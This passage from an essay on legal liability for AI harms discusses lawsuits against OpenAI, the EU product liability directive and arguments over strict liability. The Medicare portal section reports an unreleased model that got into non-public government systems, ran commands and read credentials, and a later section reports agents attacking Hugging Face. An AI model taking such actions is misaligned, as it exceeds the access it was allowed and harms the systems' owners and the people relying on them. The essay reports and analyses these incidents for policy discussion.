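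| Florida State University shooting | Federal court in Florida | OpenAI sought dismissal of the amended suits in November |

*OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (The Answer San Diego) covers the Adams case. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) covers the latest step in the Florida litigation.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI reportedly argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, that the First Amendment protects its conversations, and that the company had no duty to tell the police. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that in Florida the company says it isn't liable for somebody else's criminal use of factual information. None of these defences depends on ChatGPT having acted by itself, and AB 316 leaves them all open.

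The new European directive would settle some of them differently. It counts software as a product and doesn't let companies use contract terms to limit their liability to an injured person. A court could still reduce compensation if the person's own fault had contributed to the harm. If the Tumbler Ridge allegation about the two employees is true, the main failure was a human decision not to act on a warning, which fits the law of fault better than product law.

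### The Medicare portal

Some of the harm AI agents cause comes from models that companies have not yet released. In June 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a government system connected with Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached medical records or data on individual patients.

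The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly available address. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, he said the company should have handled its responsibilities better.

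Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that he now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts. He called the breach accidental but did not use the model's independence as an excuse. This is accountability in Nissenbaum's sense because Kwon came forward to explain, although he did so only after the prime minister had made the breach public.

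Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Liability law is of little use to people who don't know anything has happened to them. A duty to report incidents would address this, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one.

In October the Australian government, which had set up a task force, was considering such a duty, reviewing its own computer systems, and examining whether the breach had broken the law. OpenAI said it had begun monitoring models in real time during training and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. When it found another breach, in New South Wales, it alerted the state government within 48 hours.

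The EU's new product directive would offer little help with a case like this. It compensates people, not governments, and a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. This is why van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview programme (Jahangir, 2026), also raises the question of harm before commercial release as part of the renewed debate over liability.

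California has taken a different route in its suit over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had described agents that took dangerous actions "no human directed". In Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta rejects stories of rogue AI and calls the attack the predictable result of putting growth before safety. His office says it was "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state has yet to prove these allegations, but Bonta places the fault in the decision to start the test, as Wiener would have.

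### The case against making makers pay

One objection to strict liability is that makers must pay for the harm their products do but can't charge for all the good. Suppose a free health chatbot helps 1,000 people a year to recognize a dangerous illness and wrongly reassures ten others, each of whom suffers £200,000 of harm. If every wrong answer counted as a defect, the maker would owe £2 million a year. The maker might then withdraw the chatbot, and the 1,000 people a year it helps would lose that help.

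If the maker is excused, the ten injured people have to bear the cost. With a million users, a charge of £2 each would cover it. Product liability also requires a defect, and a court need not treat every mistake as one. The objection still has some force where users won't pay even a small charge, perhaps because they don't expect to fall ill. In that case, a public compensation fund might work better than a lawsuit.

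Once a developer publishes an open model's weights, it can't recall or correct the copies on other people's computers. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. The exemption protects volunteers, but someone injured by the free software may have no manufacturer to compensate her. It doesn't cover companies that supply open models commercially, and a manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product may still be liable.

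Makers also object to liability for misuse. A library isn't liable because a murderer read its chemistry books, and OpenAI makes a similar argument in Florida. The argument is good if the chatbot only supplied facts that anyone could find, but weaker if its design encouraged a disturbed user over months of conversation. The directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, and it doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured person when a defect and someone else's act together cause the injury. The plaintiff still has to establish a defect, so the maker isn't liable for every crime.

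Strict liability for makers could also make deployers careless, if they expect somebody else to pay. A hospital, for example, might give an agent more access than it needs. The best response is to keep deployers liable for their own fault while makers are liable for their products, as the directive does by leaving national fault law in place. The withdrawn proposal would have made fault claims easier to bring.

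### Payment without blame

Under strict liability, a court that finds a product was defective and caused harm can order the company to pay without finding that the company did wrong. The judgment therefore doesn't answer Matthias's question about blame.

A company can also deserve blame without owing compensation. If a developer carelessly tests a dangerous agent and by luck it does no harm, regulators may punish the developer for breaking a rule, but product liability doesn't apply because nobody was injured.

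Fault cases come closer to judging blame, since a court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. In California, a jury may also award punitive damages if it finds malice, oppression or fraud. But an inexperienced employee may be negligent even while doing her best, because negligence means falling below a standard of care.

Many cases never reach a judgment. A company can settle without admitting liability, as the factory does in "The Monkey's Paw". A family may accept because the money matters a great deal to them, or because a trial could take years and expose private conversations. Parents who want an explanation more than money may have to refuse the offer and go to court.
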